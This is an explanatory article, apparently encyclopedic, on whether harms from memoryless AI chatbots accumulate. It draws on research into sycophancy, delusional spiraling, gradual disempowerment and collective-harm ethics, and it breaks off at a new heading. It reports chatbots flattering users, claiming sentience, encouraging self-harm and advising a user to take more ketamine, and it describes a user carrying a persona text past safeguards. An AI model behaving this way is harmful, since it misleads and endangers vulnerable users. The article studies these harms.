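# Whether harms from AI systems without memory accumulate, and how

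## What a stateless AI system is and where past conversations leave traces

A stateless AI system keeps nothing from earlier conversations. Its answer depends only on its fixed weights, its settings and its current input. The large language models behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are stateless in this sense. They are programs that continue text, and answering a question does not change their weights.

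Harm from a stateless AI system may accumulate even though the model carries nothing from one conversation to the next. Statelessness seems to limit harm, because there is no obvious way for a bad answer in one conversation to make the model's answers in the next one worse. But the same person can come back many times and remember earlier conversations, and a provider runs the same model for hundreds of millions of people, so the effects of unconnected conversations may add up. Whether harm accumulates therefore depends on where the effects of a finished conversation can go, and tracing them requires being clear about which part of a chat product is stateless.

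### How a chat model produces an answer

The weights are the numbers inside a model, many billions in a large one. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers users. Software splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

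Write x for the input text, θ for the weights and s for the settings, such as how much randomness the software allows when it picks a token. The answer y then comes from a probability distribution P(y | x, θ, s). Let h be the history of all earlier conversations. Statelessness is the claim that, once x, θ and s are given, h makes no further difference:

P(y | x, θ, s, h) = P(y | x, θ, s)

A user who asks the same question in two separate chats may well get different answers, but the difference comes from the random choice of tokens, not from the first chat.

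This leaves a puzzle, since anyone who has used a chat assistant knows that it can refer back to something from ten minutes ago. The explanation is that the software around the model sends the whole transcript again at every turn. Suppose a user opens a new chat and writes that her sister Ana is vegetarian and that she needs a dish for Ana's birthday. The model suggests a mushroom lasagne. She then asks for quantities for six people, and after that whether Ana can eat the parmesan in the recipe. (Traditional parmesan contains calf rennet, so perhaps not.)

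The first request to the model holds one message. The second holds three: Ana's opening message, the lasagne suggestion and the question about quantities. The third holds five, which include the fact that Ana is vegetarian, so the model can give a sensible answer about the cheese. The nth request holds 2n − 1 messages, so the software sends n² messages in total over n turns. The model processes the opening message n times, each time as new input.

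The next morning the user opens a new chat and asks again whether Ana can eat parmesan. This time the question is the only conversation message in the request, and the model has no information about who Ana is or what she eats. A session is one conversation from start to end, and the software sets its boundaries by choosing what to send to the model. Each session starts without messages from earlier conversations, but it usually begins with the provider's standing instructions and any that the user has set.

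The companies explain this arrangement to developers. Anthropic states in its developer guide that its interface is stateless and that developers must always send the full conversational history. In the guide's example, a two-word greeting makes a request of 12 tokens and gets a reply of 6. When the developer adds one short question, the next request is 30 tokens because it includes the greeting and the reply. Anthropic also notes that developers can write Claude's earlier replies in a transcript themselves. The model continues from an invented conversation just as it would from a real one, because it has no record of its own to compare it with.

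OpenAI tells developers that each text request is "independent and stateless", but it also offers an interface that it calls stateful. The developer sends an identifier for the last response, and OpenAI's servers supply the earlier turns. The model still has to process those turns again with each request, so OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input every time.

The context window is the text a model can take into account when producing an answer, including the conversation so far, and its size is limited. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning, and gives the example of GPT-4o, an older model with a limit of 128,000 tokens. When a session outgrows the window, the software has to leave something out. Google's developer guide *Manage application history* suggests sending only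 the most recent turns or replacing older ones with a summary. The model can therefore lose track of a fact even within a single session, if the software has dropped it.

### Storing, remembering and training

An AI can have no memory of past conversations even if the company keeps records of them or uses them to train the next model. People who hear that "the AI has no memory" may think the company does neither. Four claims in particular need to be distinguished.

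| Claim | What would make it true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no memory | Only the weights, the settings and the present input affect the answer | The product may add notes from old chats to the present input |
| The product has no memory feature | The software adds nothing from past sessions to new ones | The provider may keep every transcript |
| The provider stores no logs | The provider keeps no copy of the conversation | The user may keep a copy, and so may anyone she sends it to |
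| The provider does not train on chats | No conversation goes into the data for a later model | The provider may still store conversations and feed them into new sessions |

A memory feature is software around the model that stores material from past sessions and inserts it into later ones, while the model itself remains stateless. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) describes this as "non-parametric" memory, meaning that the information sits in external files, outside the model's weights. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan also separates the core model from the app around it. For the model, he writes, "each output is its own independent universe", while the app may hold logs of the entire interaction, including background reasoning that the user never sees. Company language sometimes obscures this distinction. Anthropic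 tells its customers that memory turns Claude from "a stateless chat interface" into a collaborator that builds understanding over time. The interface does change in that way, but the model still works only from what the software gives it.

Products combine the four properties in ways that are easy to misunderstand. A developer who sends requests through OpenAI's stateful interface is using a stateless model, and OpenAI doesn't train on her data unless she consents. But OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, and this limit doesn't apply if she attaches the response to a stored conversation object.

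If an ordinary ChatGPT user switches memory off, her past chats remain, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if she later switches it back on, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's Claude does not later form memories from conversations held while the user had paused memory. OpenAI also reserves a limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI uses chats to improve its models. It is on by default on the personal Free, Plus and Pro plans, and a user can turn it off while keeping her chat history. Even then, OpenAI's account of how it uses data says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply may send the entire conversation into training.

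When a Claude user deletes a conversation, the memory entries that came from it remain until she deletes those as well, and the same can happen with saved memories in ChatGPT. A transcript can also persist without any memory entries. Claude's incognito chats leave nothing in memory or in the user's chat history, but Anthropic retains them for at least 30 days, and on a company account the organisation's owners can still export them.

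A chatbot can treat reading from memory separately from writing to it. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no new memories but can draw on existing ones if the user chooses. Google warns that switching off personalisation for one Gemini chat does not prevent Gemini from saving that chat and using it to personalise another.

### Which assistants have memory switched on

As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer memory features, which are on by default for many users. According to Ireri, xAI added long-term memory to its assistant in April 2025.

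According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide whether to make it available. If they do, it is on by default for each member in most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, and off by default in older ones. Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in.

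ChatGPT's memory has a longer history, and its defaults depend on where the user is. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current memory system in June 2026, dates the first version to April 2024, when ChatGPT mostly saved facts that users told it to remember. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without users having to ask. According to the May and June 2025 entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had to enable the use of chat history themselves, while everyone elsewhere who already had memory on received it automatically. OpenAI now notes that features and controls vary by plan, region, platform and workspace.

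Gemini also uses past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users around the world, with Europe to follow. Users must separately agree to give Gemini access to their Gmail, photos and search history.

A fair number of the people who talk to stateless models are therefore using products that are not stateless. But users can turn these features off, and developers who build directly on the models start without them. Systems with no memory at all are still in use, and they are the harder test of whether harm can accumulate.

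### Where a past conversation can leave a trace

Earlier conversations can change a model's input or the weights of the next model, although they make no difference once the input, weights and settings in the equation above are fixed. They can also change things in the world that never reach any model. A channel is a route by which one interaction with an AI system affects later interactions or other people. Channels can run through four main places.

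- The user. She learns something, forms a belief, makes a decision or tells a friend. When she comes back, what she took from the last session shapes what she asks in the next one. She may also copy the old answer into a new chat, in which case she is doing by hand what a memory feature does automatically.
- A memory store. Where the product has one, it puts notes or passages from old sessions into the input of new ones.
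- The weights of later models. The weights are fixed only for a given version. If a provider trains the next version on a conversation, that conversation can influence answers to people who had no part in it.
- Files, code and web pages. A user can save what the model wrote and put it to work. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can edit the files itself. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents in ChatGPT with their own cloud computer that continue to work between conversations, and ChatGPT users can already publish websites from a chat. A page on the open web can come back to a model later, through a search or in its training data.

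This list omits stored logs because a transcript that no person or program ever reads again affects nobody. A log becomes part of a channel when a memory feature retrieves it, a provider trains on it, or somebody gets hold of it. Zweifel-Keegan's worry about breaches concerns the last case. Any of these can happen long after the user has forgotten the conversation.

The number of conversations matters even if they leave no traces. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in September 2025. If each of them opened a new session with memory and training turned off, then never thought about it again, no information would pass between sessions, but the total effect would still grow with the number of sessions. The sessions would also not be statistically independent, because many would run on the same weights and share any flaw in them.

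## What it means for harm to accumulate

The idea that statelessness limits harm rests on a short argument:

1. Harm compounds only if something carries the effects of one session into later ones.
2. A stateless system carries nothing from one session into the next.
3. So the harms of a stateless system do not compound.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Premise 1 covers anything that could carry an effect forward, while premise 2 covers only the system. The argument also requires that nothing outside the system carries the effects forward, which is often false.

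Suppose a man who takes the antidepressant sertraline feels well and asks a chatbot on Monday whether he can stop. The chatbot says yes, when it should have told him to ask his doctor about reducing the dose slowly. By Friday he is dizzy and sleeping badly, so he opens a new chat and asks what helps with dizziness. The model has no record of Monday's chat, so unless he mentions the sertraline, it may well direct him to information about ear infections, and he loses another week. Monday's mistake made Friday's answer less useful by causing symptoms that he then asked about without mentioning the drug. A system with a memory might have done better, because it could have asked about the sertraline.

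Zweifel-Keegan's remark that each output is "its own independent universe" is true of the model, but not of the person who reads the outputs one after another. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) warns against the related mistake of concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because none of the answers in a sample was unacceptable. In the sertraline case, a reviewer who saw only Friday's chat would probably pass it.

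Even with the missing premise in place, the argument would show only that the harms do not compound. They could still add up.

### Additive, compounding and correlated harm

Additive harm grows only because more separate instances occur. If a chatbot's bad travel advice costs each of a thousand strangers £20, they lose £20,000 in total, but the thousandth traveller is no worse off than the first. Harm can add up this way without anything passing from one session to another.

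Harm compounds when earlier harms make later ones more likely or more severe, as in the sertraline case. This requires something that carries the effect from the earlier harms to the later ones.

Failures are correlated when they tend to occur together because they share a cause. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about ten people get a wrong answer. If the answers all depend on a single flaw, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The average is ten in both cases, but the variance of the total is much larger in the second. No wrong answer causes another, so the harm is still additive. It could compound if all thousand people then went to the same hospital and the last to arrive had to wait.

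### How much of the harm persists

A small invented example shows how much depends on what happens between sessions. Suppose that each week a chatbot without memory leaves one more person in a town believing that antibiotics cure colds. Each week, too, a tenth of the people who believe this learn better. Write x(t) for the number of believers after t weekly sessions, starting from zero. Then

x(t+1) = r·x(t) + d

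where d is the harm each session adds and r is how much of the earlier harm persists. Here d = 1 and r = 0.9. The number of believers climbs towards 10 and levels off, because at that point one person a week gives up the belief and one takes it up.

If every hundred believers also persuade fifteen other people a week, r becomes 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. After 50 weeks about 209 people hold the belief, although the chatbot has misled only 50. For any r other than 1, the total after t sessions is d(1 − r^t)/(1 − r).

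| r | After 10 sessions | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing persists) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 (everything persists) | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 209 | 2,610 |

When every harm lasts and none causes another, r is 1 and the harm is additive. When r is above 1, the total grows faster and faster. Harm can also compound when r is below 1. If every hundred believers persuaded only five others a week, r would be 0.95 and the total would level off at 20 instead of 10. So compounding harm levels off as long as people recover from it faster than it spreads.

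The formula has no term for the system's memory, though memory may change d or r. A chatbot that remembers a user's penicillin allergy may give her fewer dangerous suggestions, which lowers d. If it has stored a mistake about her and keeps repeating it, the mistake lasts longer and r rises. But r can exceed 1 even when the system has no memory, as it does in the town.

Real harms don't follow this pattern exactly, because the town eventually runs out of people to persuade and people do not recover at a fixed rate. It would also be hard to measure r in time. After four weeks the total is 3.4 if r is 0.9 and 4.3 if it is 1.05, a difference that a short study could easily miss. Studies of returning users give some idea of how much persists in practice.

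### Repetition and feedback in one person's use

Li and colleagues use "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. Repetition can make an answer seem more credible. Order matters because a request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Information persists when it still has influence long after the user gave it. Feedback occurs when the assistant's last reply shapes what the user asks next. Li and colleagues don't assume that every assistant has a memory feature or updates its weights from each chat.

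Li and colleagues' main example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges her distress and offers a plausible interpretation, and none breaks any rule. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming her account, learns which explanations she accepts, and tailors its reassurance to her more closely. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens in every system.

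Without memory, the assistant can no longer learn from one session to the next which explanations she accepts. But she still opens each new chat with her own version of the quarrel, and the last chat may have made her surer of it. If the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, it will agree with the more confident version just as it agreed with the hesitant one. She carries the effect from chat to chat, so it can build up even if the model behaves the same way every time.

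Li and colleagues say that repetition is not itself harmful. People learn by repetition, and someone who practises German with a chatbot every evening is presumably improving. They also cite studies reporting that, over the course of a week, people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. Anyone who calls a pattern of use harmful has to name a bad outcome and show how it relates to the use. A later answer may also correct an earlier mistake, which would lower r in the formula.

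For this reason they hold that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. A count of bad answers would miss their order and whether the assistant later corrected any of them. It would also miss harm that builds up through answers nobody would mark as bad. Counting still matters for a population, though, and Li and colleagues themselves note that modest effects may become consequential across many people.

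This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from social media. It gives good reasons to look for these mechanisms in chatbots, but it doesn't show how strong they are there.

### Accumulation across a whole society

The same distinction between one bad event and a slow build-up appears in arguments about the largest risks from AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two ways AI could lead to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse.

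She likens this second path to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total does not. The comparison is also useful for stateless systems. A car engine keeps no record of earlier trips and burns fuel in much the same way on each one, but the carbon dioxide builds up because it stays in the air.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and governments are too busy at home to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

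No single problem in the scenario is enough to end civilisation. In her account, the combination is dangerous because society loses its ability to correct itself as disruptions accumulate, so each new one is more likely to make things worse. In the formula, r would rise as x grows. Suppose r is 0.9 while the total is below 8 and 1.05 once it passes 8. With d = 1, the total passes 8 at the sixteenth session and then grows without limit. With d = 0.7, it levels off at 7. In this case, a modest cut in the harm each session does could prevent a disaster if it came before the total reached the threshold.

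Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. She also responds to the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything, arguing that its complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs. She does not say where those thresholds lie, so the hypothesis includes no estimate of how close any society is to one.

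Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe harm that can build up without a final shock. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. Wages and other payments for labour make up around 60% of US GDP. If AI replaced most of that work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

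A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live off oil revenue. They also argue that losses in one area would cause losses in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on shaping regulation and public opinion, and so gain more power. Attempts to stop the process might just move the problem. People who lost their wages and lived on state support, for example, would depend on a state that needed them less.

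Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this could happen while each AI system does what it was locally asked to do. Someone who checked the systems one at a time could find nothing wrong. Money, laws and institutions would carry the effects forward, so the argument doesn't require AI systems with memory. It is still an imperfect guide to stateless chatbots, because systems that replaced most workers would probably keep records and work on tasks for months. The argument also concerns a future in which AI can do nearly all human work, and they do not claim to have measured the arrival of that future.

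### Whether many tiny harms make a serious wrong

If no single session does anyone noticeable harm, one could argue that nobody has done anything wrong, however many sessions there are. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case he called the Harmless Torturers.

In the "harmless torturers" thought experiment, a thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that very slightly increases the current on all thousand victims' machines. Together, the presses cause every victim the same severe pain as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, so each can say that his own button made no difference. Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*, finds that the case seems to apply to a great many situations.

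Almost everyone thinks the torturers act wrongly, but it is hard to say why. One explanation is that each torturer harms his victims imperceptibly, and a thousand such harms add up to a lot of harm. Parfit also gave an explanation that applies whether or not any one torturer causes pain. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* quotes him as writing that the torturers "together impose great suffering on a thousand victims". On this view, an act can be wrong because of the group of acts it belongs to.

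In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to do without both explanations. He writes from the standpoint of consequentialism, the theory that acts are right or wrong because of their results, and argues that each act matters because it *might* make a difference.

His main example is buying a chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken, for example, any one of them could have gone without and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. But a shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the order of a whole extra crate, so her expected effect is one chicken.

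More generally, if n similar acts together cause a harm B, and each is equally likely to be the decisive one, the expected harm of each is B/n. Kagan thinks a consequentialist should condemn such an act if B/n is greater than the good it does.

The same calculation can apply to a chatbot. One more reassuring answer is very unlikely to persuade a man to leave his job. But if one such answer in ten thousand does, a provider that gives ten million of them should expect a thousand resignations. Some of those might be good decisions, which is one reason Li and colleagues ask for a specified bad outcome. Still, the answers aren't harmless just because any given one probably changed nothing.

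The torturers look harder to deal with in this way, since no button seems to have even a small chance of making a felt difference. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. He imagines one victim and a machine with a thousand switches. With every switch off the victim feels no pain, and with every switch on he is in agony. The switches are turned on one at a time, and at each step he is asked whether he is in pain. If each step felt exactly like the one before, he would have to give the same answer every time and would still say no at the thousandth switch. But by then he is in agony and would say yes, so his answer must change at some step, which means at least one switch changes how he feels.

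The change may be very slight. At one setting the victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred, and at the next, eleven times. He might not notice the difference if he compared the two directly. For Kagan that is enough, because every torturer then has some chance of making the pain worse.

Nefsky replied the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. She takes up another of Kagan's examples, a village where everyone catches one fish too many and the fish population collapses. Kagan assumes that one particular fish triggered the collapse. Nefsky answers that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that cannot. If so, no single fish triggers the collapse, and the shopper's calculation does not apply.

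A defender of Kagan could say that the damage comes in degrees. Each missing fish would make recovery a little slower, so each catch would do a small harm. This seems a more natural description of many harms people worry about with chatbots, such as loneliness or dependence, which have no obvious starting point.

Even where there is a threshold, the odds of reaching it may not be 1 in n. Budolfson (2018) argues against Kagan's kind of answer in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Supply chains contain buffers, such as spare stock. A shopper who knows about them may have good reason to think that sales are far from the point where one more chicken matters, and her expected effect is then much smaller than one chicken. Kagan accepts a version of this. He says that if a reliable caller told him exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, a consequentialist could not object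 to his buying the 67th.

These disputes are about people who each control one small act, but a chatbot's provider chooses the model for every session. Like someone who holds all thousand switches, it cannot excuse the total harm by pointing out that each switch does very little. That excuse is more tempting for a company that supplies one of many chatbots, or for a user who adds one more misleading post to the web.

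It also matters who receives the small harms. The Harmless Torturers' thousand small increases in pain all reach the same victims, who end up in agony. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* also discusses the Single Torturer, whose one button gives an imperceptible shock to each of a thousand people. A model that very slightly misleads a thousand strangers, once each, is closer to this second case, and perhaps none of them ever notices a difference. Anyone who accepts that harms can be imperceptible can still add the thousand together. Kagan, who finds it hard to believe in a pain that nobody feels, would ask whether the shock pushed any of the thousand over a threshold. If one person returns to the model a thousand times, the small effects can build up in her, and researchers can check whether she is worse off.

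## How harm to one person can grow when the system remembers nothing

A simple mathematical model shows how a user's belief in something false can grow even if only her own mind carries it forward. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built the model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) to explain delusional spiraling, their term for cases where long exchanges with a chatbot leave people very confident in outlandish beliefs. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

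### A simulated user and a bot without memory

The model has a user, a bot and one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Suppose they are safe. The user starts undecided, giving each answer a 50% chance. Each round then has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
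2. The bot draws two new pieces of evidence, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true. The share of sycophantic replies is π.
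4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She is naive, in that she assumes every reply is impartial.

Evidence that points to danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each reply that reports such evidence multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one such reply takes her to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and a second takes her to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A reply that points to safety divides her odds by 1.5, which cancels one reply that points to danger. To be 99% sure of danger, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, she needs twelve more replies that point to danger than replies that point to safety.

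Chandra and colleagues describe the rounds as one long conversation, but the bot doesn't use the earlier ones. Although its formula for a sycophantic reply refers to the belief the user will end up with, the claim that raises her belief the most is the same whatever she believed before. The reply therefore depends only on her latest message and the new evidence, and the results would be identical if she opened a new chat for every round. Chandra and colleagues don't say this, but it follows from their equations, in which only the user's belief passes from one round to the next.

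The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from none to total, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial bot this was very rare, because it takes a long run of misleading evidence, and the chance of one is below 1%. The rate was significantly higher even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. A fully sycophantic bot ignores the evidence, so the user becomes certain of whichever answer she happened to lean towards early on, which is wrong half the time.

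Some of this damage comes from the bot saying false things. To separate that effect from the effect of sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that makes random claims without regard to the user's opinion. It misled users less often than the sycophantic bot at every level above zero. If all its claims are random, the user's belief follows a random walk, and a standard calculation gives it about a 23% chance of reaching 99% in the wrong direction within 100 rounds. The sycophantic bot more than doubles that chance because the harm compounds, with each reply making her more likely to voice the opinion that the next reply will confirm.

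If q is the user's belief in the falsehood, then under these settings the next reply supports the falsehood with probability πq + 0.4(1 − π), which exceeds one half when q is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. Above this tipping point, the next reply is more likely than not to take her further from the truth, while below it the evidence tends to pull her back. If half the replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is 60%, which an undecided user reaches after a single misleading reply. If fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no tipping point. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues for a rough estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, which would put the tipping point between 54% and 60%.

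Those percentages are not predictions about real people. Chandra and colleagues chose the 3/5 and 2/5 for convenience, and their simulated user has no other source of information and never forgets anything. But real use could be worse in one respect. The simulated bot draws new evidence every round, so if it were impartial, the user would be right to count each reply separately. A real chatbot asked the same question in a second chat may repeat its mistake, and a user who takes the repeated answer for a second opinion will count the same error twice.

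### Truthful bots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that could only say true things. The rate of spiraling fell but still rose with the level of sycophancy, because the bot could choose which truths to tell. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one points to danger, even though vaccines are safe. A sycophantic bot could report such a piece whenever there was one, while an impartial bot would report one only 40% of the time.

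The tipping points show how much the restriction helps. Each is the level of confidence in the falsehood that a naive user must reach before the next reply will probably make her more confident. These figures also come from working through the model's settings.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Bot that can invent evidence | Bot that must tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | No tipping point |
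| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has heard that chatbots may be sycophantic. She tries to work out how sycophantic this one is from its replies while learning about vaccines. She spirals much less often than the naive user at every level of sycophancy. But when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic, she still spirals significantly more often than she would with an impartial bot. At higher levels the risk falls, because a bot that agrees with everything is easy to recognize as sycophantic. A bot restricted to the truth is more dangerous to her than one that invents things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective facts are harder to spot.

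They conclude correctly that warnings don't eliminate the risk, but the remaining risk in their model is small. Because the warned user understands how the bot works, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The naive user's chance can be 50%. Most of the danger therefore comes from the naive user's mistaken trust in the bot, rather than from sycophancy that no reasonable person could see through.

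This also weakens their claim that ideal reasoners set an upper limit on how well real people could resist. A stubborn person who ignores chatbots would do better than the naive user, even if she reasons badly. But a warning may help real people less than it helps the simulated user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet they continued to spiral.

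### What nineteen users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team created 28 labels for what a message might contain and had one of Google's Gemini models apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time.

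More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5% of them the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations lasted, on average, more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages.

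Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

A user can also carry a conversation forward by copying text from it into a new one. In the logs, one user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the provider's safeguards. The chatbot described a character who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this text into several new conversations and kept revising it, so each new session began with a version that earlier sessions had shaped. The chatbot eventually replied that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

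Other users devised rituals and coded messages to transfer "their" chatbot from one session to the next or to check that it was still the same one. One invented a special greeting for this and came to believe that the chatbot was building a new AI system just for them. The forgetting itself distressed these users. Fear that a chatbot would be erased came up repeatedly, and Moore and colleagues thought that this fear fed delusions about AI companies.

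It's hard to tell how much of the continuity in these logs came from the users. Most of the chats whose model Moore and colleagues could identify were with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, whose memory feature may have supplied some of it. One user had 984 conversations over 583 days, but five of the logs contain only one conversation each, so whatever those five show could have built up within a single transcript.

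A more basic limit is that the sample contains only bad cases. These 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well, so the percentages can't show whether the chatbots caused the delusions, or whether sycophancy was more common here than in ordinary conversations.

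### Drift within a long conversation

A model's behaviour can also change during a conversation, because its earlier replies become part of its input. Geng and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, found that models responded substantially differently to questions such as moral dilemmas after ten rounds of discussion. One user in Moore and colleagues' sample began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

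Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 users to estimate who was influencing whom. They had a language model mark whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model to see how well earlier delusional messages, from the user or the chatbot, predicted later ones from each.

Their model works much like the formula for the town where people believe antibiotics cure colds. Every delusional message adds to a running total, and part of the total fades with each turn. The model has four such totals, because the user and the chatbot can each influence themselves and each other. The half-life is the number of turns for half of a message's influence to fade. The last column of the table follows from how stateless systems work, and Mehta and colleagues did not test it.

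| Influence | Half-life in turns | Share left after one turn | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | In a new chat without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 76% | × 3.0 | Gone |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 75% | × 1.5 | Can stay with the user |
| Chatbot on the user | 0.8 | 42% | × 1.5 | Can stay with the user |
| User on the chatbot | 0.5 | 22% | × 1.3 | Gone until the user writes again |

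A delusional message from a user affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted longer and was, on average, the largest of the four influences. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion. Their model fitted the logs much less well when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, which counts against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway.

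These are still correlations over time. If a user stops sleeping and becomes manic, for example, the user's messages and the chatbot's may both become more delusional without either causing the other. The chatbot's apparent influence on itself may also partly reflect the subject, since a conversation about telepathy tends to stay on telepathy. Most human raters also judged that about a third of the user messages the language model marked as delusional were not.

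If the estimates are roughly right, the strongest influence works through the transcript, and a new chat starts without one. When a user closes a conversation that has drifted for 300 messages and opens another, the model's earlier agreement is no longer in its context. This advantage of statelessness is a reason to expect less harm from many short sessions than from one very long one.

However, this protection works only if the user starts a new chat, and nothing forces them to. The longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' sample had 5,067 messages. If the software drops the oldest part of a long transcript, it could remove the sensible opening and keep the recent delusions. A new chat also doesn't change what the user already believes. If they open it by stating the delusion as fact, the new conversation may soon drift the same way, because users influence the chatbot most right after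 they write.

### A four-week trial of ordinary users

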